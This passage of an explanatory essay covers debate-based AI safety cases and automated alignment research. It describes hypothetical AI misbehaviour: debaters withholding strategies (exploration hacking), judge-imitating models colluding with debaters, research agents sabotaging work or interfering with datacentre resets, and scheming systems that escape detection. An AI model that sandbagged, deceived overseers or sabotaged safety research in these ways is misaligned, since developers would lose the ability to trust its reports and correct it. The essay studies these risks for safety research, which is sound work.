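To show that the system is good at debate, a developer needs evidence that neither debater could do much better with a different strategy. A developer can easily observe that rewards have stopped rising, but it is much harder to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it. One proposed test is to stop training one debater, Alice, and continue training her opponent, Bob, against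 her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get robust guarantees against exploration hacking and call this a major gap. They also have only weak evidence that ordinary training can find the best strategies, since the relevant theorem covers only games simple enough to write out as a table.

Good debating also has to produce correct answers. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with the full process that Irving describes, in which people rule on every branch of an argument. A developer would need a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as that process, and evidence that the answers are true. Prover-estimator debate has such a proof for stable arguments, but the sketch has only a placeholder for evidence that research questions are stable. The protocol also lacks cross-examination, so a debater could still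 exploit an ambiguous word.

People's answers to the final questions must also be free of large systematic errors. A developer could test this on questions with known answers, but the results might not carry over to other questions. Most verdicts would come from a model that imitates human judges, and that model might misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Since the imitator doesn't have to be superhuman, Buhl and colleagues suggest using a model that can be shown to be incapable of such deception. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. The training experiments support this, since debaters soon learned to exploit a judge's preference for long critiques.

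The developer would continue training the system during deployment to keep it honest. Every answer and action would go through a debate, and the system would learn from the verdicts. A system that had behaved well only during training would still be under pressure to behave well. The developer would have to show that the updates were frequent enough and reached every copy of the system, and perhaps that the system couldn't switch them off.

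For the final claim, Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, then ask how many bad actions the agent would need to sabotage a piece of research and how likely it is to take that many in one run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and each has a 1% chance of being bad. The chance of sabotage is below one in a million if it requires 30 bad actions, but about 97% if it requires only five. A developer would have to estimate the required number by imagining possible attacks, and a system that keeps improving through training might find an attack that needs fewer bad actions.

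The calculation also depends on errors being spread evenly. An average error rate of 1% over 100 runs could also mean 99 perfect runs and one in which every action is bad. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for the agent to plan across runs, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset. They add that it might coordinate across runs without any communication between them, because every run uses the same underlying model.

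### Why the argument stops at low stakes

When one bad action can cause a catastrophe, developers can't tolerate even occasional errors. Continued training doesn't solve this, because it corrects the system only after the harm. The developer would instead need a guarantee that the system won't behave differently when it recognises a real opportunity to do damage. Buhl and colleagues therefore confine their argument to low-stakes use. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong version of it even there, and they expect it not to cover the most dangerous superhuman systems.

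In one proposed extension of the argument, a developer could have the system propose many candidate actions and debate them before it carries one out. If 1% of candidates are bad and the debates stop 90% of those, only about 0.1% of the approved actions will be bad, and the chance of an error in 100 decisions will fall from 63% to about 10%. But the debates may stop far fewer than 90%, because the errors that survive debate training are likely to be ones that a second debate of the same kind would also miss.

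Another hope is that people make fewer mistakes when the consequences are severe, so the remaining errors are mostly harmless. That may be true of a judge who slows down for an obviously dangerous proposal, but a debater that wants a dangerous proposal approved has a strong incentive to make it look routine. Buhl and colleagues say they are far from confident in these ideas.

### Using debate for one consequential decision

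A debate may improve a single irreversible decision, even though the government making it can't average its errors over thousands of cases. Suppose an island's health ministry wants to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria and is considering releasing some with a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population. An AI system recommends the release and estimates that it is safe. Its opponent points out that the estimate depends on an unstated assumption that the mosquitoes will stay on the island, although a ferry sails to the mainland every week.

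The defender replies that the crew sprays the ferry with insecticide. The opponent accepts this but says nobody has measured how many mosquitoes survive. The two sides now agree on almost everything else, and the ministry knows its decision depends on that number. It can put traps on the ferry for a season before it decides.

The debate has identified the question that the decision depends on, but it can't settle that question because neither debater knows the number. In a comment, Irving listed conditions for debate to work, one of which is that the honest debater knows how to answer the claims in its argument correctly. Many high-stakes decisions don't meet this condition because they depend on facts that nobody has collected yet. A judge who has to pick a winner anyway will be choosing the better speaker, so the ministry should let the judge rule that the missing facts must be collected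 first.

Debate is also better suited to stopping an irreversible action than to approving one. Suppose an unsafe release would do 50 times as much harm as a safe one would do good. The ministry should release the mosquitoes only if the probability that they are safe is above 50/51, or about 98%. Suppose also that this probability starts at 80% and that the judge is right 90% of the time, slightly more often than the human judges in the best hidden-story experiment.

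| Result of the debate | Probability that the release is safe |
|---|---|
| No debate | 80% |
| The defender wins | 97.3% |
| The opponent wins | 31% |

Even if the defender wins, the probability is still below the 98% threshold. If the opponent wins, the ministry has a strong reason to stop.

Repeating the debate can reduce this problem, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time. Buhl and colleagues would use a paper from the datacentre only if it survived all of several debates. If the ministry required five wins out of five and the judge's errors were independent, only one in 100,000 unsafe releases would pass, although 41% of safe releases would fail. But suppose 5% of unsafe proposals exploit a mistake that the judge makes every time, such as trusting any claim about insecticide. Five wins would then raise the probability of safety only to 97.9%, again just below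 the threshold. A sixth debate with the same judge would hardly help, and the ministry would learn more from the traps.

Delay can also cause harm, so the protocols that return no answer to an unstable question are safe only if doing nothing is safe. If the ministry waits for a season, people will catch malaria who otherwise wouldn't have. A patient who is bleeding heavily may be harmed more by waiting than by getting the worse of two treatments.

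Some of the disagreement may be about values rather than facts. The mainland's government may object to any risk, however small, from a project that benefits only the island. A debate can make this conflict explicit, but a judge can't resolve it by finding an error. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions involving value judgements from their safety case, but most important public decisions involve such judgements.

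### When AI systems do the safety research

AI companies may soon have to decide, based on safety research by other AI systems, whether to deploy a system more capable than any person. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI, describes a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. The agents' research is used to estimate the probability that the next system is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys that system.

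Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear standards of success. Others require judgments that people systematically get wrong, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model reveals about a different, more capable one.

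Scientists have made serious mistakes of this kind before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the ether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Physicists had time to correct their mistake, but a developer who deploys a misaligned system because of a wrong assessment may not get the chance to correct it.

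Debate should be good at catching some errors in such research. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. A reviewer who read only the results would see a well-behaved model. An opponent who had read the code could point to the file name, and the judge could assess the objection in a minute.

Debate is less suited to combining the results of many studies. Suppose a study always comes out reassuring if the next system is honest, and half the time if it is scheming. If the chance of scheming starts at 50%, ten independent reassuring studies would lower it to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the method all ten share cannot detect scheming in this system, and so always gives reassuring results, the chance of scheming is still about 17% after ten reassuring studies, even if each study's data and calculations are correct.

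Ten separate debates, each about the analysis in one study, could miss an assumption that the studies share. In a debate about the whole assessment, the opponent could make that assumption a separate sub-claim, "this method works on this system", for the judge to examine. That helps only if the opponent knows what the studies share. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some correlations will be unknown and that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. A developer could ask an agent to select a few key papers for people to read closely, but would then have to trust the agent's selection. Experts may also disagree about whether the assumption is true once the opponent has identified it, and splitting up a question helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

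This problem also weakens the claim that a research agent in a sealed datacentre is low-stakes. Resetting the datacentre erases the agent's working state, but the company keeps the agent's papers. Each paper may be able to do only a little harm, but the decision to deploy a new system may depend on hundreds of them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that an agent could sabotage research over a long period with statements that are misleading but not false.

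The risk also accumulates over generations. If each assessment has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten generations is about 40%. After the first wrong approval, the agents producing later assessments might be scheming.

There is little direct evidence on how well debate handles such research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research. In a November 2026 pilot, debate did little better than a lone judge at spotting sabotaged research.

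### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Irving discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer best known for warning that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. gustaf (2026) published an edited text of the discussion in *Transcript*. They began by surveying their disagreements, using the height of a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligent systems ("superalignment") to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

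Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as technical methods. Under the debate safety case, a company would have to keep its research agent isolated, retrain it on schedule and discard impressive results that failed a check, even if competitors were taking fewer precautions. Institutions usually learn such discipline from accidents, as nineteenth-century bridge engineers did, but the first serious accident with a superintelligent system might leave no chance to learn from it. A better debate protocol would not remove any of these difficulties.

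Irving can disagree without believing that current methods are good enough. He is a co-author of the safety case sketch and the paper on automated alignment, which describe many of the gaps. The case for his side is that researchers can close these gaps one at a time. In 2020 nobody had a protocol that stopped dishonest debaters from winning with arguments whose flaws neither side could find, and by 2025 there was one for stable arguments. Early AI systems could work on the remaining problems under tight restrictions, while mistakes would still do little harm. Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, also suggest that a proof of a low average error rate would in practice be a good reason to expect a system to be aligned more generally.

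Both positions are compatible with debate not yet being reliable enough for the highest-stakes decisions. They seem to disagree mainly about whether low-stakes research can produce a solution before somebody has to make a high-stakes decision. The machine-checkable theory that Irving's organisation, Resolution, plans to automate would avoid part of the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe, but people would still have to judge whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a real system.

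Time may also be short. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless progress slows. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control such a system, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving their successors. People would then have to decide whether to trust that solution when they were least able to check it.
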